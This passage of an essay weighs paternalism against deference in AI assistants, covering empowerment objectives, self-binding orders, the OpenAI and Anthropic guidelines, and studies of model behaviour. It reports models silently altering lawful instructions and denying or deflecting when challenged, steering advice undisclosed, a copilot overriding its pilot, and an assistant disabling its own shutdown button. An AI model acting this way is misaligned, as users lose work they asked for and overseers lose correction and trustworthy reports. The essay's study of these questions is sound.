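Here $A$ is a sequence of actions the person could take from her current state $s$, and $S_T$ is the state of the world $T$ steps later. The mutual information $I$ is how much we learn about $S_T$ by knowing $A$. If the person can reliably bring about any one of $k$ results, her empowerment is $\log_2 k$ bits. Alice has 3 bits of empowerment over dinner if she can choose among eight dishes, and 1 bit if she can choose between two. The assistant can increase her empowerment without knowing which dish she wants.

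This is an advantage when her goal is hard to guess. Du and colleagues simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks, with an assistant that could move the blocks but didn't know where the person was going. When the person started in the centre of the grid, an assistant that tried to infer the goal from a large set of candidates succeeded in half of the trials and put a block on top of the goal in the others. An assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time, though the person needed more steps. Goal inference worked better when the set of candidates was small and contained the right one.

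In a second experiment, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot that could change their commands. Du and colleagues trained the copilot on the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

and used the variety of positions the craft could reach as a rough substitute for empowerment. With a small value of $c$, people landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% when $c$ was zero. But when the researchers set $c$ too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. A hovering craft can still go in many directions and a landed one can't, so the copilot kept the pilot's options open by preventing the one thing the pilot was trying to do. Dinner has the same structure. Once the assistant places an order, Alice goes from eight possible dinners to one. An assistant that cared only about her empowerment would never order.

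Later versions measure something closer to the influence people actually use. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines effective empowerment as

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = E\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, I(a_t^{H}; s^{+} \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are how the person and the assistant behave, $a_t^H$ is the person's action at time $t$, $s^+$ is a later state, and $\gamma$ gives less weight to the distant future. If Alice orders the burger every night without fail, her order carries no information, so her effective empowerment over dinner is zero however long the menu is. An assistant with this objective gains nothing tonight by keeping the other dishes available to her. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, raising effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum level of reward. But the guarantee is for the average over a wide range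 of goals a person might have, so it doesn't ensure that Alice gets what she asks for on a particular evening.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant, training it to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. They took the longest continuation of human-written code whose probability, as estimated by a language model, stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next three words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The first two have a combined probability of 0.72 and all three have 0.43, so the assistant learns to write two words and leave the third to the programmer. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted a larger share of them.

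An assistant like this would fill in Alice's address and leave the choice of dish to her. That seems right, and it doesn't override her, since she can reject any suggestion. But it would also fill in the burger if she nearly always orders one, and predictability is a poor guide to which decisions a person should make themselves. Bob's doctor may be certain that he will refuse the feeding tube, but still has to let him make that decision.

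Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals a person can attain:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

For each goal $g$, $C_g$ is the probability that Alice attains it if she tries, reduced for any delay. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more. With $\zeta = 2$ and no delay, two dishes she is certain to get provide $\log_2(1 + 1) = 1$ bit, while four dishes she has only an even chance of getting provide $\log_2(4 \times (\tfrac{1}{2})^2) = 0$ bits. An assistant that never carried out an order would leave her unable to attain most of her goals, so this assistant eventually obeys, though it may ask her to confirm first. In one example, where she makes mistakes 10% of the time, it waits for an order and one confirmation before acting.

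Even so, this assistant would override some choices. If Alice asks for something she could hurt herself with, the assistant will provide it only if it believes she most probably won't hurt herself, because an injury would reduce what she can do later. Heitzig and Potham also show that, in most versions of a simple model, the assistant lets the user pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because permanently losing its help would reduce the user's power.

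One person's choice can also be outweighed by gains to other people. Heitzig and Potham add up power across a population in a way that gives extra protection to those with the least. In one setting of their formula, if someone has only two options, no gain to three people who start in the same position can justify taking that choice away, but a large enough gain to four can. This protection is strong, but it still weighs one person's choice against gains to others, as in Chappell's footbridge argument.

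An assistant that counts only its own user's options protects other people even less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated assistants that maximised one user's effective empowerment while a bystander pursued goals in the same space. Depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the environments. Similarly, Alice's assistant could reserve tables at six restaurants to keep her evening open, leaving her neighbours with nowhere to eat.

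A designer could instead use empowerment as a limit by forbidding the assistant to reduce it, but ordering dinner and signing the gym contract both reduce it. If people are free to use up their options, a rule that protects their choices has to differ from one that preserves their options.

### When a choice is voluntary enough

Mill allowed a passer-by to hold back the man at the damaged bridge because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. He thinks the bridge is sound, so he hasn't chosen to cross a damaged one. Similarly, if Alice is allergic to sesame and doesn't know that the burger bun contains it, she hasn't chosen to eat sesame. An assistant that holds the order while it tells her isn't opposing any choice she has made.

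Feinberg developed this idea into a theory of when choices are voluntary enough to deserve protection. Ignorance, coercion, drunkenness, exhaustion and strong passing emotion make a choice less voluntary. He considers a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient doesn't believe the drug is harmful, he has chosen to take a harmless drug, so a doctor who refuses him isn't overriding his choice. If he knows the danger and wants the pleasure anyway, his request may be fully voluntary, and refusing it for his own good would be hard paternalism.

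Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm is larger or harder to reverse. If Alice orders a burger when she is tired and hungry, the assistant has little to check beyond her allergies. If she is just as tired when she tells it to put all her savings into her employer's stock, it has good reason to ask whether she knows the risk, and perhaps to suggest waiting until morning.

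A designer could set the standard for serious decisions too high for anyone to meet, and the assistant would then let people choose only when little was at stake. As Grill pointed out, an anti-paternalist also can't test whether a choice is voluntary by asking whether it is reasonable. A better test would let Alice pass without agreeing with the assistant. Before cancelling her scan, for example, the assistant could check that she knows what the scan is for and what she might miss. If she answers correctly and still wants to sleep in, it cancels the scan. This test won't catch every involuntary choice, and an assistant that communicates by text may not be able to tell if she is drunk. But the test limits the assistant to questions of fact and has a definite end.

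In *Free to Fail*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) report two experiments, with more than 14,000 Americans, on how people treat each other's mistakes. Each participant could intervene in another person's choice between a certain $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The participant knew that the other person was mistaken about the odds and was going to take the gamble, but would have preferred the $4 if he had known the true odds.

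In the first experiment, about 85% of participants who could tell the other person the correct odds did so, compared with about a third of those who could only remove his choice and give him the $4. Both interventions gave him the option he preferred, so someone who cared only about satisfying his preferences would have had no reason to treat them differently. It hardly mattered whether he had miscalculated the odds or received false information about them.

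Informing is popular partly because people who disagree about freedom can all accept it, so its popularity doesn't show that most participants value freedom above welfare. In the second experiment, Bartling and colleagues also asked some participants to pick an option for the other person, and did not let them leave the choice to him. About 70% picked the $4. From the pattern of answers, the researchers estimate that 34% of people will inform but not restrict, and that another 35% are willing to do either. A further 18% also judge only by welfare, but think the gamble is better for him whatever he would prefer.

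People are less restrained in some other situations. In *What Motivates Paternalism*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) let participants decide which sooner and later payments another person could choose from. Participants often removed the impatient options, even though they could have given advice instead, and believed they were helping. They seemed to be aligning the other person's choices with their own ideals rather than removing temptations they themselves would have wanted to resist. Neither study settles what an assistant should do.

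### When an earlier order forbids a later one

Alice's instruction to refuse her unhealthy food is harder to deal with because she later withdrew it. She made both choices, and both may have been voluntary and informed, so an assistant can't resolve the conflict just by doing what she chooses.

People have good reasons to want orders that bind them later. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The gamblers who locked their own betting accounts did something similar. If the assistant always follows the latest order, Alice loses this kind of control over her life. She can ask it to help her resist a burger, but it will stop helping as soon as she asks for one.

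There are also good reasons to let her back out. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that the law doesn't let people make binding promises to themselves, because whoever receives a promise can always release the person who made it. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. When he does ask in middle age, she may feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man and that the older one can't release her. But if the older man is so different from the younger that he can't release her, it is unclear what right the young man had to give away the older man's land.

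A designer can choose among several rules. Suppose that in one case Alice wants the burger because of the smell from next door, and in another her doctor has told her the health scare was a false alarm.

| Rule | Tempted by the smell | Health scare was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The latest order wins | Orders the burger | Orders the burger |
| The earlier order stands for a fixed period | Refuses | Refuses, although her reason for the order has gone |
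| Cancelling the earlier order takes effect after a day | Refuses tonight, and she will probably not want to cancel | Refuses tonight and orders the burger tomorrow |
| Release only on terms she agreed in advance, such as her doctor's approval | Refuses | Orders the burger once the doctor approves |

A waiting period can separate temptation from a change of mind without the assistant having to judge which it is. In the earlier example, Alice gave later gains and losses half weight, so she preferred the burger tonight but the salad for any later meal. If cancelling her order has no effect until tomorrow, she still prefers the salad for that meal and has no reason to cancel. But if she has come to care less about her health, the salad's benefit might be worth only 3 units to her, less than the 4 units of enjoyment she gives up by eating it. She then prefers the burger tomorrow as well, and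 she cancels. The waiting period works only if she realises that she would give in tomorrow, and if the temptation doesn't outlast it. It also makes her wait a day when she has a good reason to cancel.

Release on agreed terms is more flexible, but Alice has to think of the terms beforehand, and she may not foresee a power cut that leaves the burger restaurant as the only place open. Such terms can also give control to someone else, as the nobleman did with his wife. A waiting period is probably the better default for someone who wants to bind herself but has no particular terms in mind.

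If Alice hasn't clearly asked to be bound, her latest order should win. People often give instructions without meaning to restrict themselves, and an assistant that held her to every old remark about her diet would be unbearable. Her actual instruction is ambiguous because she didn't say what to do if she withdrew it. The assistant could have avoided the problem by asking her at the start. She should get the burger if she had said nothing, but if she had asked for a day's delay, enforcing it tonight would carry out her own decision about how to decide.

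The assistant must also keep to the terms reliably, or they are of little use. Heitzig and Potham argue that an assistant that maximises people's power will make binding commitments about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. Stricter terms are easier to justify when the assistant only declines to help, because Alice can still order the burger herself. If it also controlled her bank card, she couldn't, so it should require a much clearer instruction before holding her to an earlier decision.

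### When the assistant frames the options

So far, Alice has known what she wanted. But she will often ask what there is to eat, and the assistant's answer will affect her choice. Scientific American's *The Ethics of Paternalism* argues that anyone who designs products or environments shapes people's choices, and that ignoring the issue of paternalism doesn't preserve their freedom.

Even an assistant that wants her to have as much choice as possible has to leave things out. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who picks the option she wants more often when the menu is short. If $b$ measures how carefully she chooses, the number of options that gives her the most power is about

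$$k = \frac{e^{b} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $b = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is about six dishes. Alice then picks the dish she wants about 60% of the time, compared with about 16% if she were offered forty. But the formula treats all dishes alike, so someone still has to decide which six to offer. If the assistant leaves out every burger, Alice may end up with a salad even though no one refused her anything. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) uses "paternalism by omission" to mean keeping people uninformed so that they choose what someone else prefers for them.

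A rule against overriding choices doesn't prevent this, because the assistant acts before there is a choice to override. Telling people less to avoid influencing them doesn't solve the problem either. Sunstein notes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that an opponent of paternalism can still welcome some nudges, such as allergen warnings. The assistant could ask Alice how she wants her options sorted and tell her when it has left some out. For an important decision, it could also describe the options in more than one way. If she makes the same choice each time, the wording probably didn't determine it. If her answer changes, as Thomas's did when his doctor described the operation differently, she should at least see each description before she decides.

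Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a way to remove an assistant's motive to steer a user towards orders that are easy to obey. The assistant would rank outcomes only when the user's instructions are the same in each. If she ordered a burger, it would prefer a hot one to a cold one, but it would have no preference about whether she ordered a burger or a salad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such a system at scale. And although the assistant would have no reason to push her towards the salad, it would still have to list one of the dishes first, which could influence her choice.

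### The good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, more broadly, aligning assistants with an ideal of good assistance. In their view, a good assistant doesn't presume to know a person's preferences for certain, or assume that what she wants in one situation carries over to another. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It understands the values behind her preferences, and lets them develop without manipulating her. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm them.

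Much of this is good advice for Alice's assistant, which would ask what she cares about, tell her anything important about the food, and avoid describing the salad as the obvious answer. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also write that a person's values "can take priority over their immediate requests and preferences". If Alice values her health, an assistant could use this to justify refusing the burger. An assistant that respects her autonomy and stays neutral about which option is best should order the burger. The ideal includes both considerations but gives no rule for deciding between them.

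They take the priority of values from a theory of assistance in London and Heidari's *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023). On this theory, an AI system assists someone when it enables her to better advance the plans and projects that matter to her. London and Heidari object to definitions that count help with any goal as assistance, because some goals are trivial and have little to do with a person's well-being. Ordering a burger may well be a trivial goal, but that doesn't entitle the assistant to refuse, since Alice can have authority over small matters as well as large ones. London and Heidari themselves distinguish assistance from unjustified paternalism.

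Developers could try to specify the ideal by training an assistant on people's judgements of good assistance, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. The result would depend on what they asked. People who behaved like most participants in *Free to Fail* would teach it to inform users and leave them free to choose, while people who behaved like those who removed others' impatient options might teach it to hide the burger. The assistant would learn what people think a good assistant does, so a designer who wants it to defer to Alice would have to make sure the standard included deference.

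### Modelling users as Kantian agents

Wright (2023) proposes in *Humanity Compatible* that an AI system should interpret people as autonomous agents in Immanuel Kant's sense, not as bundles of preferences. For Kant, people can choose their own ends and act on moral reasons. He calls this capacity humanity and considers it the basis of their rights. Wright is responding to Stuart Russell's design for machines that learn what people want, which also underlies assistance games.

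The main example is a patient who declines a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. Wright argues that a preference-based model has to treat her refusal as a mistake. An assistant using that model might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. A Kantian assistant would accept that she wants to be well and needs the treatment for that, but would not conclude that she has chosen to have it. It would first respect her refusal, and then help her overcome her fear.

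For Alice, this means the assistant orders the burger and then perhaps offers to help her plan next week's meals. It can think that she is being irrational by her own standards without treating that as permission to refuse her. This is an advantage over any approach that can't justify following her choice, or admit that it was a bad one, without explaining away the choice or her better judgement.

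But the assistant's deference here comes mostly from the order of priority, which is separate from the model of the user. A designer could give the same priority to an assistant that represents Alice by a reward function, including her fear of pain and the appeal of the smell from next door. That assistant would calculate that the burger scores −6 and order it anyway. Another assistant could regard her as a Kantian agent who is failing to pursue her own ends, and decide to pursue them for her. Wright's assistant doesn't do this because it also follows a rule of respect.

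Kant's own moral theory could even give the assistant new grounds for disapproval. He held that people have duties to themselves and that gluttony violates them. An assistant that interpreted Alice's aims through his moral law might attribute to her a commitment to moderation that she has never had. It still couldn't withhold the burger, because Kant didn't think that others may force people to fulfil such duties, but it might lecture her.

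Others think Kantian respect is too impersonal. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2022) discusses Robin Dillon's idea of care respect, which involves responding to a particular person's needs and promoting her well-being as well as leaving her alone. An assistant that practised it might notice that Alice orders fast food only after bad days at work, and ask how she is. This could be kinder than just processing the order. But care can also become a reason to take over. The paper mentions someone who guides a visually impaired person without asking, which may be considerate but is disrespectful because it reduces that person's control. If the assistant asks Alice about her day and she says she just wants dinner, it should order the burger.

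Her earlier instruction complicates this answer on Wright's view too. If she told the assistant to make her wait a day before cancelling her diet, she willed both the delay and the burger, so an assistant that puts respect for her will first still needs a rule for which decision to follow.

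## How current AI assistants are instructed and how they behave

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should treat a user's requests. To compare them, suppose Alice tells her assistant to put all her savings into her employer's stock. She is well rested, knows that a diversified fund is safer, and has no dependants. The purchase is lawful and the risk is mostly hers, but the assistant expects her to regret it.

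### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company describing faithfulness as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

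Taken alone, that phrase describes preference satisfaction. If security in old age matters more to Alice than owning her employer's stock, her order is only evidence of what matters to her, and other evidence could outweigh it. Some of the new guidance fits this reading, such as the instruction that GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, should use past conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend and prefer.

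But the Spec also has a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Because the chain ranks instructions by who gave them, Alice's neighbour would have no place in it, even if the neighbour's advice were good.

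OpenAI's passage on users who might change their minds, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), shows most clearly how the two ideas fit together. OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. GPT should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it, so GPT can raise that possibility. But GPT shouldn't treat its guess about what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

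An assistant that treated orders purely as evidence would not need this distinction. If it were 95% sure that Alice would choose the fund after a week's thought, it would already have most of the evidence her decision could provide. Under the Spec, the prediction gives GPT a reason to speak to her, but not to act as if she had chosen the fund. GPT should point out that her wages and savings would depend on the same company, and perhaps suggest that she wait a day. If she still wants the stock, GPT should buy it. Mowshowitz likewise takes OpenAI's position to be that the model should warn people who are making a mistake but let them go ahead.

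The Spec handles opinions similarly. Users can ask GPT to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't do so merely because it predicts they would like to hear that perspective. An assistant that satisfies preferences would treat a confident guess about what Alice wants the same way as a request from her.

In the Spec, an instruction seems to be evidence of what the user has chosen, and to have authority once that choice is clear. This authority is more limited than Bob's authority to refuse his feeding tube. If Alice's bank built the assistant and told it not to buy single stocks, GPT would presumably refuse to buy them for her however much she insisted. The bank might have good reasons for this rule that have nothing to do with her welfare. Alice's power to direct GPT comes from her place in OpenAI's chain of command, whereas Bob can refuse surgery because it is his body.

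Valuing human agency can give GPT a reason to carry out Alice's order or to refuse it. Newsroom America reports that valuing human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. If GPT treats this as a goal, it has a reason to refuse purchases that could leave Alice with few options later, much as an assistant that maximised her choices would refuse the gym contract. The warning about paternalism suggests that agency is instead a limit on GPT's own conduct, which favours buying the stock.

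Minimising harm raises a similar question, because it includes considering the foreseeable consequences of GPT's actions, such as the loss of Alice's savings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. People could still disagree about whether that includes protection from themselves. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers, and so give little guidance on hard cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, since a reminder may be all the user needs, but Alice's is harder because she has already been reminded.

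### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) starts from the model's character. Anthropic wants Claude to be very helpful to the people it works with and to society, while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. It compares Claude to a person who can "have good personal values while also being extremely good at their job". Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules of action and the constitution as an account of character and virtue.

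On this approach, Claude should handle Alice's savings as a decent and competent person would in its place. The comparison with a job points towards buying the stock. A good stockbroker warns a client who wants to put everything into one company, then carries out the order because it is the client's money. A close friend of Alice's might refuse to help, but a friend hasn't agreed to act on her instructions. The broker's good values affect how the warning is given, because a broker who cares about Alice will make sure she understands it and won't hurry her.

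Whatever Claude decides about the order, its aim of avoiding deception rules out buying the fund and letting Alice think she owns the stock. An assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences could have a reason to do this, just as it had a reason to tell her that the restaurant had run out of burgers.

Good character can help an assistant in situations that no rule anticipated. Relying on it also leaves more to the assistant's judgement, including how much a user's welfare should count once she has made up her mind. Anti-paternalists think only the user should decide that. A rule that the assistant must carry out an informed user's order is easier to check, since an auditor only has to see whether the assistant did so.

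### Changing the work without telling the user

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) ran a check of this kind on business tasks, giving 145 lawful and clear instructions to each of 15 models, for 2,175 tests in all. The tasks included drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, writing a personnel policy and updating a company's internal software. A model could add suggestions to what the user had requested, as long as it kept them clearly apart from the main draft. The study counted a silent override when a model weakened or altered the instructions without pointing this out.

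Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The next highest rates were 13.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. The difference between the Claude models and the rest was widest in four areas:

| Area | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Sensitive personnel matters | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
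| Financial and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |
| All 12 areas | 36.2% | 5.8% |

These are overrides in the ordinary sense, and they are worse because the models don't disclose them. A manager who doesn't know that a draft was altered may send it to a client instead of changing it back. The results also fit badly with Anthropic's aim of a model that isn't deceptive, although a model might alter a draft without intending to mislead.

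It is less clear that the overrides were paternalistic. A personnel policy affects employees and a contract affects the other party, so a model that softens either may be protecting someone other than the user. If it softens a contract because the user's company might otherwise lose a lawsuit, it is acting more like the assistant that swaps Alice's burger for a salad. The override rates don't distinguish between these cases.

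A low rate of silent overrides doesn't establish that a model treats instructions as binding, either. The model may have had no objection to the task, or may have learned that users rate drafts highly when they match the request. A model that openly refused would also have a low rate, but would give the user even less of what she asked for.

AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides, each in a four-turn conversation. In 75.4% of these conversations, Claude explicitly acknowledged that it had substituted its own judgement. In 20%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The acknowledgements help only users who already suspect a change.

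### Advice that leans towards the model's opinion

An assistant that carries out every order can still influence which orders it receives. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested this influence with 220 questions that have no agreed answer. The questions cover public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software design and how much authority AI systems should have on matters of knowledge. One is whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake.

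The researchers first made each of six models choose a side and treated that choice as the model's own position. In new conversations, they then asked for three kinds of help. In the first, they asked the model to argue for a given side. In the second, a user mentioned leaning one way and wanted help thinking through a question they described as someone else's. In the third, the decision was the user's own.

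Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive number means that the reply favoured the side the first model had chosen. Let $s_1$ be the score when the user leans towards that side, and $s_2$ the score when the user leans away from it. Pradhan and colleagues calculate

$$m = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}$$

$m$ measures how far the model's own position moves its advice, and $d$ measures how far the user's position moves it. Suppose a model thinks people should report colleagues' mistakes. If its reply scores +3 when Alice leans towards reporting and +1 when she leans against it, then $m = 2$ and $d = 1$. The model recommends reporting in both cases, but less strongly when she is reluctant. A model that always backed Alice's side as strongly as possible would have $m = 0$ and $d = 4$.

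When asked to argue for one side, all six models did so with almost no trace of their own position (average $d$ = 3.87). They differed much more when a user wanted help thinking. On public policy, Ministral 14B, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly went along with the user's view, Grok 4.6 pushed its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All the models pushed their own positions hardest on moral questions. They also followed the user less when the decision was the user's own, with $d$ falling by half a point on average.

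The models that followed users most closely were not necessarily the most respectful of their choices, because a user who states a leaning hasn't yet made a choice. If Alice says she is inclined to keep quiet about her colleague and asks for help thinking it over, she has only asked the assistant to help her think, and repeating her view back to her does this badly. Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy, and an assistant trained to win approval would show it whether or not it had any regard for her decisions. An assistant can disagree with Alice and still defer to her decision, just as Bob's doctor can argue for the feeding tube as long as he doesn't operate.

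However, a patient can tell when a doctor is arguing for surgery, whereas the models often didn't make it clear that they were arguing for a side. Alice can't allow for an adviser's bias if she mistakes the advice for a neutral summary. In the conversations about someone else's decision, replies criticised only the user's side 46% of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16% of the time when it had chosen the same side. Of all these one-sided replies, 85% didn't mention that the model had its own view. Sonnet disclosed its view in 42% of them and Grok in 1%.

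Assistants that decline to give a verdict also differ in whether they have a strong position to withhold. When they had to choose a side on public policy, Muse took a strong position on 73% of questions and Sonnet on only 4%, yet Muse stated none of its positions in 282 replies.

Pradhan and colleagues have some evidence from inside the models that a model forced to choose is expressing an opinion it already had. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect which side the model would choose. On public policy, the probe was right about Ministral 88% of the time, compared with a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies followed the user almost perfectly. Altering the internal activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice in two of the three models whose workings the researchers could examine.

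The experiment had no human users, so it can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. It also stopped before the user decided. A model that pushed Alice to report her colleague might still help her write the colleague a friendly note instead, if she chose that.

### Whose choice the assistant is following

A randomised trial suggests that an assistant's leanings can have a large effect. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 professional analysts used an AI coding agent to study data and recommend whether to continue a policy. Before making the recommendation, they made four decisions about the analysis, each with two defensible answers. For each of these five choices, a coin toss determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that answer, and the analysts didn't know about the coin toss.

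The analysts sided with the agent on the four analytical decisions 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But the earlier decisions had already strongly influenced the recommendation. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations just from which way the agent had leaned on those four decisions, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation.

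More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. They may have found the arguments convincing, in which case the choices were theirs in an ordinary sense, since people often make up their minds by listening to someone.

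This is awkward for both aims. A deferential assistant does what Alice chooses, but if she nearly always chooses what it recommends, its deference gives her little control. The aim of satisfying preferences has a further problem, because an assistant that learns from her choices may be learning its own leaning. Suppose Alice is indifferent between two pension plans, and follows the assistant's suggestion 86% of the time. If the assistant models her as noisily rational with $\beta = 1$, and forgets its own influence, it will infer that the plan it suggested is better for her by

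$$\ln\left(\frac{0.86}{0.14}\right) \approx 1.8$$

units. Had it suggested the other plan, it would have inferred the same advantage for that one. Either way her choices seem to confirm its advice.

The analysts were doing professional work on a question with more than one good answer, so they lost little by going along with the agent. People may resist more when a decision concerns their own lives or when they already know what they want. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of whether experts really make the decisions people assume they make. No agent acted against an analyst's instructions, so the trial did not test overriding.

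### People who hand over their decisions

Some people go further and ask the assistant to decide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this and related patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that summarises conversations without revealing them to the researchers. They define someone as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Because they couldn't see what happened in people's lives, they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone in this sense.

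Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 conversations, or around 5,000 of those in the study, showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The potential for disempowerment was higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness than in technical ones.

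In some of these conversations, Claude called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without first asking what the user valued. Other users asked for complete romantic messages, sometimes over a hundred or more exchanges, and Claude wrote them and said how many hours to wait before sending them. A few users treated Claude as a master or guru and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

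Deference would produce much of this. The users asked for scripts and verdicts, and Claude supplied them. But some people who sent the scripted messages regretted it, writing that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. A defender of preference satisfaction would say that the assistant left these people worse off by their own standards by doing as they asked. An assistant could have prevented some of the regret without refusing anyone, for instance by asking what the user wanted to say before it wrote the message.

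Suppose Alice asks the assistant to decide whether she should leave her partner. If it respects her choice, perhaps it should answer, since she has chosen not to decide for herself. In the lottery experiment, over a quarter of participants would have paid not to choose. An assistant that aims to strengthen her ability to act for herself would hand the question back to her. For Sharma and colleagues, whether Alice is disempowered depends on whether she ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit her values. They don't regard handing over a decision as disempowering in itself, and note that adults sometimes enter such relationships willingly.

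Their measure therefore concerns how well people's actions fit their deeper values, rather than whether an assistant defers to them. It includes actions that others take on their behalf. If Alice values her health above her dinner, a burger she orders freely can still conflict with her values. But Sharma and colleagues don't think an assistant should choose her values for her. They write that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's, "however well-intentioned, risks disempowering them".

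### Training assistants for wellbeing

Assistants learn partly from ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that, among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of rated conversations with this potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the people who submit ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

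The researchers also examined a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer and supplies the reward for training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the more disempowering of two replies. This supports the complaint in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* and the position paper on well-being that training on immediate approval neglects how users fare later. Sharma and colleagues allow for another explanation, that many people have a lasting wish to defer to someone. If so, ratings collected a month later might be much the same.

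Whether training an assistant for users' wellbeing is paternalistic depends on what the training changes. Suppose a developer rewards each reply for the user's satisfaction now plus its predicted effect on her over the following ten days. This is the sum that gave Alice's burger a score of −6, so the assistant will learn to refuse to order it. The developer could instead use the predicted effect only to choose among replies that do what the user asked. The assistant would then order Alice's burger, but might learn to mention that the restaurant also does half portions, or not to praise her decision. It would also write her romantic message, after asking what she wanted to say. This second kind of training can reduce flattery and dependence without giving the assistant a reason to act against the user.

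Some users might want the first kind. A developer could offer it as a setting that users turn on and off themselves, with the assistant telling them whenever it holds something back. By Dworkin's definition, refusing Alice wouldn't be paternalistic while she consents to it. But if she can turn the setting off instantly, it won't do much against the smell from next door. If she can't turn it off tonight, it needs clear terms, like any order meant to bind her later. Her consent is also weaker evidence than it looks if she only turned the setting on because the assistant recommended it, since the analysts readily adopted their agent's suggestions.

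Telling Alice when the setting affects a reply is the easiest of the three safeguards to justify. It would have exposed the silent changes that AlShikh counted, and it lets her turn the setting off if she dislikes what it does. But it doesn't make a refusal acceptable to someone who never agreed to the setting, because Alice would know that the assistant had overruled her but still wouldn't get the burger.

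### How a test could separate the two aims

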